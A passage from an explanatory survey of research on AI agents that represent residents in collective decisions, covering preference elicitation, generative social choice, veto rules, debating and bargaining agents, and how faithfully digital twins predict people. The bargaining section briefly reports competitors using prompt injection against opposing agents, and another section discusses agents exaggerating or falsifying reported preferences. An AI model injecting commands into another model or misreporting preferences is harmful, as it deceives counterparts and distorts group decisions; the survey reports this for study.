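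The rule also assumes that asking would remove the doubt. When the random-utility model gives the nurse a 62% chance of choosing a package, she may have a firm view that the program hasn't learned yet, in which case one question would settle it. Or she may be nearly indifferent and would answer differently on different days. Asking her then gains very little, because neither answer would be much of a mistake. The student's agent would be very unsure about the clean-up clause and might rate it as important, so under the rule it would ask her. But her answer would depend mostly on how the agent worded the question. A short explanation of the clause would take longer than a question, but it might help her more because it could give her a view of her own.

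In a vote of the whole town, the rule would lead an agent that considered only its owner's interests never to ask her anything. The nurse's vote had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the result, so even if her agent has a 10% doubt about a decision worth 5 to her, her expected loss from a guess is only 0.00025. If every agent reasoned this way, the council would receive 20,000 guesses, reproducing the rational ignorance of the owners. But if a wrong result would harm every resident as much as it harms her, the expected loss to the town is 5, which easily justifies the question. The council could avoid the problem by requiring each agent to act as though its owner's answer would decide the vote.

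### Agents that are wrongly sure

The rule works only if the agent accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong. An agent is *well calibrated* if its predictions are right about as often as it expects. For example, when it is 90% sure, it should be right in about nine out of ten cases. The table shows what can happen when an agent is poorly calibrated, again with a penalty of 0.3 for each question.

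| Clause | Agent's doubt | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lighting | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | No |
| Noise | 1% | 8 | 0.08 | No |

The agent is 99% sure of the nurse's preference about noise because she has favoured night-time work in every vote for years. But she moved to day shifts last month and now sleeps at night, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong. The real expected loss is close to 8, which makes noise by far the most important clause to ask about. The agent doesn't ask, so it never learns about the new shifts and stays just as sure when the next offer arrives.

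The agent's record of questions and answers won't reveal the problem either. The agent asks only when it has some doubt, so the record contains no cases where it was sure and wrong. A designer who used this record to check the agent's calibration might find the calibration excellent. The random-utility model can have the same fault when it has little data, as when ten identical answers made the eleventh look certain. Running a language model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer doesn't solve this, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time.

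One remedy is for each agent to ask its user some questions at random, including ones whose answers it predicts with high confidence. A single person can't answer enough of them to measure a small error rate, but the town could combine the results. Suppose each of the 20,000 agents checks one prediction made with 99% confidence. If the agents are well calibrated, about 200 of these will be wrong. If 2,000 are wrong, the council knows that the agents are overconfident and can make all of them ask more often, but it still won't know which of the unchecked predictions are wrong. The nurse could help her own agent more by telling it about her new shifts, if she knew they mattered.

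### Choosing what to ask about

Language models can also reduce the number of questions by getting more out of each answer. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang et al., 2025) studies this in *combinatorial auctions*, where bidders bid on bundles of items. A conventional proxy asks a bidder about one bundle after another. The paper's proxies let bidders describe what they want in ordinary language, then estimate the value of many bundles at once. If a village says "we have nobody to drive a minibus", that answer bears on every bundle that includes the minibus. The best design came close to the most efficient allocation with about a fifth of the questions that a conventional method needed, although the bidders were simulated.

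This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's worst-case result, which assumes no advance knowledge of how the items combine. A language model has a lot of general knowledge, such as that a minibus needs a driver, so it doesn't have to ask about it. It asks fewer questions by assuming that a bidder is like other people in most respects, so it will probably need more questions, or make more mistakes, with unusual bidders.

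An agent needs the same kind of assumption before it can ask its first question. Edelman and colleagues point out that nobody can pick good comparisons without some prior idea of what people value, and this applies to every system in this section. The food charity's model has seven features, and a volunteer who cares about something else can't express that, however many comparisons they make. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine features may be contentious. The features include gender and profession, which perhaps shouldn't affect who lives, and leave out how likely or serious each person's injuries would be.

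If a program lacks a feature that matters to a person, it may attribute her choices to another feature and mispredict later ones. Suppose a birdwatcher in the town wants to protect the plovers that nest on the site. No clause mentions birds, but she consistently chooses packages with dim lighting, which disturbs them less. A program with a weight for each clause will give dim lighting a high weight, as if she disliked bright lights. Its predictions will be accurate and confident until the developer offers dim lighting together with a footpath through the nesting ground. The agent will then accept an offer she would hate, and if it asks her anything first, it will probably ask how much light she can tolerate.

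An open question, such as "What worries you about the site?", would let her mention the plovers. But if she names the birds, the lorries and her grandson's asthma, and has time for only one more question, the agent has to guess which to ask about.

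## How representative agents reach a group decision

If every resident has an agent, the council can collect 20,000 predicted rankings and apply a voting rule to them, as virtual democracy does. But a voting rule can choose only among outcomes somebody has already proposed. None of the twelve clauses mentions the birdwatcher's plovers, so no package protects them, however well her agent predicts her ranking. A language model that can predict how people would rate a proposal might also write a better one.

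### Writing statements for groups

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) combine these two abilities in *Generative Social Choice*. Their method summarises many people's views in a short list of statements, or *slate*, in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. It sends two kinds of query to a language model.

A *discriminative query* asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement, which is the kind of prediction a representative agent makes. A *generative query* asks for a new statement that suits a group. It takes a set of people *S* and a number *r*, and returns

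Gen(*S*, *r*) = the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among the people in *S* is as high as possible.

If *r* is the size of the whole group, the query searches for a statement that even the least satisfied member can accept, and the result may be bland. If *r* is 1, the result can please one person regardless of what everyone else thinks.

To build a slate of *k* statements for *n* people, the algorithm starts with everyone in a pool and repeats three steps *k* times.

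1. It asks for the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating in the pool is as high as possible.
2. It adds the statement to the slate and assigns it to the *n*/*k* people in the pool who would rate it highest.
3. It takes those people out of the pool.

The table shows how six residents might rate three statements from 0 to 6. In practice, the model would have to come up with the statements itself.

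| Statement | Nurse | Mechanic | Shopkeeper | Farmer | Birdwatcher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow night work in return for a yearly fee | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Protect the water and the birds, even for less money | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Get a fair deal for the town | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For a slate of two, each statement has to represent three people, so the first query compares the statements' third-highest ratings, which are 5, 4 and 3. The algorithm picks the statement about night work and assigns it to the nurse, the mechanic and the shopkeeper. The same comparison among the other three residents selects the statement about water and birds, which completes the slate. A query for the one statement that best satisfies all six residents would have returned the third statement, which gives the council no useful information.

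Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate has a property they call *balanced justified representation*, which means that no group of *n*/*k* or more people could all give some statement a certain rating or higher while all rating their assigned statements below that level. This holds for every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of.

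For the proof, suppose the town wants five statements, and 4,000 residents would all give a 5 to some statement that nobody has written yet. While all 4,000 are in the pool, the next query can return that statement or one that does at least as well, so everyone who leaves in that round has a statement they rate 5 or higher. The first of the 4,000 to leave therefore gets a statement they rate at least 5.

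The guarantee is met if just one of the 4,000 residents is satisfied, so the other 3,999 might get statements they dislike. Larger groups have more protection. If 8,000 residents agreed in the same way, at most 3,999 of them could end up below 5, because the guarantee would also apply to any 4,000 dissatisfied members.

A generative query also has to include some information about everyone in the pool, and a language model can read only a limited amount at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the guarantee if each query covers slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people. Even if each query can cover an eighth of the population, the number of queries may have to grow exponentially with the population. The examples behind these results are contrived, because they need a huge number of statements, each appealing to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else.

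If opinions have more structure than that, each query can use a random sample. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. It grows in proportion to *k*⁴ × (*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)), where *d* is a version of the VC dimension and *δ* is the chance of failure. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as how religious people are, *d* can be as low as 4. For five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula then gives about 12,000 people, with its unknown constant set to 1. Sampling would greatly reduce the number of people queried in a country, but not by much in the town.

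### The trial on abortion policy

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion policy in their own words and to rate how well each of five example statements captured those views. Ratings ran from 0 to 6, with 5 meaning "excellently" and 6 meaning "exceptionally".

For the discriminative query, the language model GPT-4o read a person's answers and ratings and predicted their rating of another statement. When Fish and colleagues hid one of the five ratings and asked the model to predict it, its average error was 0.93 of a level. The generative query was harder because GPT-4o could write a good compromise for a group but was bad at working out which people belonged together. Fish and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to choose several possible groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and used the discriminative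 query to select the best statement.

Three of the five statements on the final slate favoured legal abortion and one opposed it. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but would allow it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each one so as to maximise the average rating. Of the 100 participants, 54 said that their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

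The figure of 84 counts only people's ratings of their own matched statement. Their average rating of all the statements in the survey was 2.74, so many of them presumably disliked much of the rest of the slate. A much simpler method did nearly as well. When GPT-4o received all the answers in a single prompt and wrote five statements directly, 78 of the same 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented.

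The more careful method seems to have treated groups a little better. Fish and colleagues looked for groups of people who would all have given the same statement from the other slate at least a certain rating, but who all rated their own statement below that level. The largest such group had five people for the more careful method's slate and nine for the simpler method's. A violation of the guarantee would have required a group of 20. The test used only the ten statements in the survey, so it can't rule out a violation involving some other statement.

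For important decisions, they suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants, as a further check. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of these statements revealed a group with an unmet claim.

### When the model makes mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, made two changes to the method. The first limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. A council with little time could ask for 100 words in all, and each group would control a share of them equal to its share of the population. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite view, two statements of equal length would mislead the reader. Under the new rule, the majority view gets nine tenths of the words.

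The second change was to allow for errors. In the revised algorithm, the discriminative query can misjudge any rating by up to *β* levels. The generative query can fall short in three ways. It may find a statement with only a fraction *γ* of the supporters it could have had, it may lose up to *δ* levels of rating, and it may overlook statements longer than a fraction *μ* of the permitted length. The slate then has a weaker form of the guarantee:

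- a group needs to be 1/(*γμ*) times as large as before to have a claim;
- its members have a claim only if their assigned statements fall more than 2*β* + *δ* levels short of the rating they would all give to some other statement.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on 2*β* + *δ* in the worst case.

Even modest errors weaken the guarantee considerably. On a scale from 1 to 6, suppose *β* and *δ* are both 1, *γ* is 0.8 and *μ* is 0.9. A group that would need 1,000 members without errors then needs about 1,390. If all of them would give a missing statement a 6, they have a claim only if they all rate their own statement at 1 or 2. *β* is the model's largest error. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion trial was already almost a full level, so its largest was probably much bigger, and the guarantee might then be empty. In simulations with artificial errors, the slates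 did much better than the worst case.

Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version that needs only ordinary text about each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average scores ranged from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, higher than those of four simpler methods on all four sets. However, the scores came from another GPT-4o prompt, since asking the original writers wasn't feasible. By the same measure, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements tested against each slate showed that a group had an unmet claim under the original guarantee. For a single prompt containing everyone's text, the range was 13% to 65%.

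### A veto for minorities

A slate of five statements could help the council understand what residents want, but the town can sign only one contract. The *Habermas machine*, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for a single statement that a whole group can support. A language model writes 16 candidates, and a model of each member ranks them. The Schulze rule, which works from pairwise majorities, then picks a winner. The machine does this four times. The members themselves then rank the four winners, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement.

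*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, February 2026) objected that the Schulze rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and the voters see no difference among the neutral ones.

Chooi and colleagues propose using the *proportional veto core* instead, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. It gives every group the power to block some outcomes, in proportion to its size. For example, a group of 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 70% of all the statements. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. In the example of the insult, any minority with more than 1% of the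 voters could block it, because its members prefer the other 99 statements.

In the town, a third of the packages cover the polluted soil with clay. Suppose some residents prefer every package without clay to every package with it. They all prefer the same two thirds of the packages to any clay package, so they can block the clay cover completely if they make up more than a third of the town. If they are only 30% of the town, they can still block the clay packages that they all rank low enough. The farmer alone can block only the 26 packages he likes least. If nobody else has a well, the core gives him very little protection, because veto power does not depend on how much he stands to lose.

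A coalition's power also depends on what counts as an alternative. If the developer offered three thicknesses of clay instead of one, 60% of the packages would include clay, and its opponents would need more than 60% of the town, rather than a third, to block it. Chooi and colleagues therefore weight each statement by the chance that an agreed source, such as a language model, would produce it. This makes the choice of source very important, and they say voters must broadly accept it. One option is to pick a resident at random, describe them to the model and ask it to answer from their point of view.

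The core can be empty when there are infinitely many possible statements, so a tolerance *ε* makes blocking harder. To block a statement, a coalition with a share *p* of the voters now has to agree on more than 1 − *p* + *ε* of the alternatives. To find a statement that no coalition can block, the algorithm draws many statements from the source. It then picks a random voter, removes the statement that this voter likes least, and repeats this with new random voters until only one statement is left.

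For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, Chooi and colleagues' formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many vetoes, whatever the size of the population. The first voter would have to find the worst of 10,800 statements. If voters compared two statements at a time, each would need about 5,400 comparisons on average, which would take 15 hours at ten seconds per comparison. Few people would do this, but their agents could. Chooi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can work with substantially fewer statements or vetoes.

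The experiments tested various methods on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze rule and plurality sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions could have blocked. Statements that a language model wrote as compromises did well, but much worse when the model was poorly adapted to the population. The experiments included no real voters, so we don't yet know whether people would accept a statement from the core as common ground.

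### Agents that argue

All these methods combine predictions of what people want, without discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents debate on people's behalf. Each agent first interviewed the person it represented. The agents then held a discussion, each sending one message per round. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy.

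In the first experiment, agents for simulated people held 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in another group's policy 69% of the time, which suggests that many of the policies were similar. Each policy could list up to ten rules, which left room for most people's favourite, so nobody had to give anything up.

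Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, in which the agents divided a budget among four priorities. For the topic of privacy, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the represented person wanted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group decides on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the match is 80 points out of 100.

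The researchers ran 5,947 discussions, each with five agents again acting for simulated people, and randomly varied each agent's instructions. The sizes in the table come from a separate set of 6,000 discussions in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models.

| What varied | Effect in the main experiment | Size with Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer messages | More influence | 0.36 points for every ten words |
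| More cooperative behaviour | Less influence | 0.34 points for each step on a ten-point scale |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | More influence | 2.45 points |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | More influence, but less than with honest ones | 2.12 points |
| Speaking later in the round | More influence | 0.44 points for each place |
| More analytical arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect |
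| The underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least | 1.28 points between the best and worst models |

These effects are sizeable compared with the benefit of taking part, which was itself small. With the Gemini models, the final budget scored 75.0 points on average for how well it matched a person's wishes if their agent was in the discussion. Budgets from other groups on the same topic scored 68.8, so taking part was worth about 6.2 points. Raising the length of an agent's messages from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half of that benefit.

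Someone who talks a lot in a public meeting has to stay and do the talking, whereas a resident could make an agent talkative with one line of instructions. If every resident did so, the advantage would presumably disappear and the discussion would get longer. Until then, residents who knew to do this would have more influence than those who didn't. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns that it can use at any point, but they haven't tested this.

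### People's views of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses published in advance, on 746 people in the United States. Every participant went through three procedures in random order, each on a different kind of AI policy budget.

In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf. With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant, combined the answers with four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated the single AI as the least fair, and the difference in fairness between the other two was not statistically significant.

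According to the paper's abstract, agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire given after each procedure, which is one of three measures of satisfaction. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final comparison and 40% for the ratings people gave during the procedures. Satisfaction with agents was therefore between the other two on every measure, but how close it came to direct discussion varied.

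Participants also gave their own preferred budget before and after each procedure. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with pluralistic agents, so people who sent an agent changed their answers about a tenth less. Some of the movement may have been the kind of inconsistency that Converse found in repeated interviews, but how much is unknown because the experiment had no group that answered twice without a procedure in between.

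Some participants said their agent had represented them accurately. Others missed having control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Compared with the average participant, people with less cooperative agents viewed pluralistic agents more favourably relative to direct discussion. If residents could choose how their agents behave, many might choose stubborn ones, which also have more influence.

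The experiment leaves out much of a real negotiation. Each participant was the only human in the discussion, so nobody had to persuade a neighbour or face one afterwards. Dividing a budget four ways is also much simpler than choosing among half a million packages, and the result had no consequences for anyone. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

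### Agents that bargain

A stubborn agent risked little in these discussions because the Policy Writer produced a budget no matter how the agents behaved. In a negotiation with the developer, by contrast, either side can walk away.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with one another more than 100,000 times in several scenarios. Much of the difference in results came from the manner that the instructions gave the agents. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value.

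Both findings can be true if dominant agents reach fewer agreements. Suppose a dominant agent wins 70 points out of 100 when it makes a deal but makes one only half the time, so it averages 35. A warm agent that wins 50 points and makes a deal nine times out of ten averages 45. The town's agent might therefore do better by being warm, unless the developer is so keen to build that it would never walk away.

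Some competitors also used tactics that wouldn't work on a person, such as *prompt injection*, in which a message contains commands for the other side's language model. Even an agent with perfect information about the nurse's preferences could lose this way. But the competitors were playing assigned roles, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents bargain for what their owners really want.

### What people tell their own agents

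So far, the residents have told their agents the truth. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, examine how much it is in people's interest to reveal. In their model, two people have to agree on a single number, and each has an agent that starts with the same assumption about what a typical person wants. The more someone reveals, the closer the agent's estimate moves from this assumption to their true preference:

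estimate = *λ* × true preference + (1 − *λ*) × starting assumption,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the average of the two estimates. Each person loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own preference, plus a cost for the effort of revealing information. Complete disclosure is infinitely costly, so nobody chooses it.

For instance, the mechanic and the shopkeeper both want the machinery to run for 15 hours a day, and their agents start by assuming 12. Each man relies partly on the other to make the case for longer hours. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each reveals only enough to move his agent's estimate two thirds of the way to 15. Both agents report 14 hours, and that becomes the decision, although both men wanted 15.

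If the mechanic is paired with the student, who wants 9 hours, each has to counter the other. Both reveal enough to move the estimate eight ninths of the way, and the decision is 12 hours, exactly the average of what they want. People who disagree therefore tell their agents more than people who agree.

In this model, sending agents never brings the decision closer to the two people's combined preferences than taking part directly does. Sending agents can still be better overall if taking part is enough trouble. One person can gain from errors in the other's agent, for example if those errors pull the decision towards an ordinary view that the first person already holds.

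Chen and colleagues study only two people. In the town, rational ignorance would extend to what residents tell their agents. If the decision were the average of 20,000 estimates, with the same costs and preferences, no resident would find it worthwhile to tell their agent anything, and every agent would report the assumed 12 hours.

People can also lie to their agents, which the model doesn't allow for. Averaging rewards exaggeration. If the student honestly says 9 hours, the mechanic can get his 15 by telling his agent that he wants 21. The student can bring the average back to 12 by claiming to want only 3. If they keep exaggerating, they end up claiming 24 hours and 0, and the decision is 12 hours, the same as if both had told the truth. But now both agents have false information about what their owners want, and either could make a bad concession on another clause.

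Whether an agent gains by exaggerating depends on how the group reaches its decision. In the main experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents that exaggerated had less influence than agents that gave honest figures. When three or more people are choosing a single number, the council could also use the middle report instead of the average. If the mechanic's true preference of 15 hours was already above the middle, he would then gain nothing by claiming 21.

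No such remedy works for complete packages in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more outcomes is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets someone gain by reporting a false ranking. An agent might work out the most useful false ranking for its owner. If the owner instead gives the agent a false ranking herself, the agent could be consistent with everything she has told it and still be wrong about what she wants.

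## How accurately agents represent the people they act for

An agent can misjudge its owner even if she has told it nothing false. *Fidelity* is how closely an agent's answers match those of the person it represents. If the nurse's agent predicts her answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right, its fidelity to her is 80%. A council that runs thousands of agents also needs to know their fidelity to the group (whether their answers are spread in the same way as the residents') and to the decision (whether the vote has the same result as if the residents had answered themselves).

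Agents can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, if they swapped the votes of two residents who disagreed, the council would still sign the right package, but both residents' votes would be wrong.

### Accurate agents and the wrong result

Suppose 10,000 residents send agents to a yes-or-no vote on the developer's final package, and 5,200 of them support it.

| Agents' errors | Yes votes | No votes | Agents that are right |
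|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 4,800 | 100% |
| 20% of all residents, at random | about 5,120 | about 4,880 | 80% |
| 10% of supporters and 2% of opponents | 4,776 | 5,224 | 94% |

Random errors switch about 1,040 votes from yes to no and about 960 from no to yes. This shrinks the yes side's lead from 400 votes to about 240, and the result flips less than 1% of the time. The agents in the last row are far more accurate, but they cast 520 supporters' votes against the package and only 96 opponents' votes for it. The yes side loses a net 424 votes, and a net loss of just over 200 is enough to defeat the package.

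So the council can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether its agents would choose the right package. It also needs to know the error rate on each side and how close the vote is. If only 5,020 residents supported the package, agents that erred at random 20% of the time would get the result right about 62% of the time.

### Tests on real people

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports a test of how well language models predict people's choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 visitors to a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on half of the visitors and tested them on the other half. For each person in the test, a model received a short description, such as a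 26-year-old liberal man in Rio de Janeiro with a master's degree, and predicted which of two policies that person would choose. Four of the six models were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

They also compared the models with a rule that assumes everyone prefers the policies of the candidate who shares their politics. When left-wing participants chose a policy from Lula's programme over one that wasn't in it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. But the models in this test were given no information about a person's past choices, so two people with the same description got the same prediction. The models were also more accurate about liberals than conservatives and centrists, and about graduates than non-graduates. If liberals and conservatives were on opposite sides of a vote, errors like these could change the result.

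Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave their agents much more information, drawn from interviews of about two hours each in which an AI asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and again two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that the agents were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this means they were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers, not that they got 85% of the answers right. Agents that knew only people's demographics reached about 70% on the same scale.

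A later revision, with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the unadjusted figures.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best agents now predict people's answers 92% as accurately as people reproduce their own when asked again. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same scale, without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency an agent closes. The best agents close about two thirds of that gap, and agents given only demographics close about a twentieth.

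The agents were worse at predicting choices that involved money. Participants also played five economic games with real payments, in which they made decisions such as how much to share with someone else. None of the agents predicted these decisions clearly better than a method that predicted the average choice for everyone, however much information the agents had about the person. This is discouraging for a negotiation in which residents have to weigh money against noise.

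An agent can predict a person's answer more accurately than her own earlier answer does. Suppose a resident is undecided about the height of the building and would choose the lower one 70% of the time. If the council asks her twice, her answers match 58% of the time, but an agent that always predicts the lower building is right 70% of the time. An agent that scores 100% relative to people's consistency, meaning it predicts their answers as well as their own earlier answers do, could therefore still be missing something about them.

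### Digital twins and the average person

A *digital twin* is an agent built to answer as one particular person would. Researchers made a public set of more than 2,000 twins from people's answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that when the same people repeated 17 tasks, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with 81.72% accuracy. A later study reports that the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

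That later study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compared the twins with simpler predictions. It ran 19 new experiments with 1,784 of the original participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article. Accuracy depended on how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. The same language model scored 74.6% when given only a person's demographics and 73.4% when given no information about them. Random answers scored 62.9%.

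A program can do well on this kind of score without being able to tell people apart. Suppose three residents rate the clay cover at 40, 50 and 60 out of 100. A program that predicts 50 for everybody is off by an average of 7 points, so it is 93% accurate. A second program predicts 20, 50 and 80. It correctly identifies who likes the clay most and least, but it is only 87% accurate.

Peng and colleagues therefore also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship, compared with 0.15 for agents given only demographics. The 500 answers helped slightly to tell people apart.

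Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, then compared several published sets of agents with a program that gives everyone the average of other people's answers to the same question. The averages were more accurate in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They looked next at how each person differs from the average. If *d* is a person's answer minus the average answer, and *d̂* is the agent's prediction minus the same average, the measure is

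R² = Corr(*d*, *d̂*)²,

where Corr is the correlation over all people and questions. Predicting the average for everybody can't earn anything on this measure. The twins in the 2025 data set scored 5.3%, and the highest score in any of the four main comparisons was 10.8%.

Some of what the twins missed was unpredictable, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much from questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable. A general tendency to give high or low answers accounted for only 6 percentage points of this, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins captured about 10% of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

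These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose best agents easily beat the most common answer. The two groups used different models, questions and scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A likely explanation for the gap is that agents do better when the record they draw on relates closely to the question. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another 40%. In the data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the twins captured about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. The lorry driver's agent has years of letters about the soil to draw on, so it should do far better on the clean-up clause than on street lighting.

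Agents are likely to represent people with unusual preferences least accurately. Karpas (2026) interviewed the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Novelli describes an "average persona effect" in which language models imitate typical behaviour well and outliers badly. The farmer is an outlier because he draws his water from a well below the site.

If agents mainly reproduce the average answer, the council could learn about as much from a poll of a few hundred residents. It could also combine the two methods by asking some residents about the actual offer and using their answers to predict everyone else's. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on other people's answers to the same question. It scored 15.4% on their measure, compared with 5.3% for the twins, which had no such answers. Similar training raised the accuracy of a smaller language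 model from 69.0% to 75.2% in the study by Park and colleagues.

Training an agent on survey answers can make it worse at predicting answers to different questions. Ahn and colleagues compared a language model's predictions before and after training it on people's answers to an earlier survey. On new questions, the trained model captured less than half as much of the question-specific part of people's answers as the original did. A council that wanted the benefit of training would therefore have to survey a new sample of people whenever the developer substantially changed the offer.

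### Feeling well represented

A resident can't run tests like these on her own agent, so she would probably talk to it for a while and decide whether it sounded like her. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) examined how reliable that impression is. Twelve people in the United Kingdom helped design agents that would represent them in household energy decisions, such as when to charge an electric car.

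Each person first answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a description of that person. In an online interview, they corrected the description and added what they thought the agent should know. They then responded to three hypothetical situations and saw how the agent responded. If the two responses were too different, a program revised the description using what the person had just said, and the agent tried again.

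In a final survey, ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. The survey also presented new situations, which participants and their agents answered separately. Some agents agreed with their participant every time on whether to support a proposal, and others almost never did. Participants hadn't seen their agents' answers when they rated them.

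The agents resembled one another more than the people did. They never chose the neutral option, and they gave "strong" answers more often than people did. When a question asked for a number, the agents' answers stayed near the middle of the scale, while people's varied widely. The agents' answers also favored general principles over particular circumstances. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be left in the cold, but that participant's agent supported it and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards".

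One question asked about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. No participant could have noticed this pattern from a single agent. One-sided errors like this can reverse a vote, and they tend to happen when agents are too uniform. If every agent supports a proposal, every mistake adds a vote for it.

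Fell argues that taking part in an agent's design can be an "overtrust engine" that makes people trust the agent more than its performance justifies. The interview corrected most of the failures it revealed, so people usually finished with a success. They may also have taken general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes, or liked the agent more because they had helped make it. Some preferred the agent's answer because it made them sound more considerate.

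Several participants said the agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their minds. One had opposed automatic control of household appliances, but after reading the agent's response, he decided that he objected only to control by someone else. The agent may have helped him work out what he thought. But he agreed with it more because he had moved towards its answer, so the increase isn't evidence that the agent had predicted his views well.

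The study shows that people can be very satisfied with agents that go on to misrepresent them. It can't show how often this happens, because it had only twelve participants, whom Fell chose for variety from a pool of volunteers. Fell warns against reading the numbers as estimates. Even in a random sample, ten out of twelve would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so the effect of participation on trust remains a hypothesis. Because nobody answered the new questions twice, some of the disagreement may come from people's own inconsistency on an unfamiliar subject.

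### Shareholders and voters

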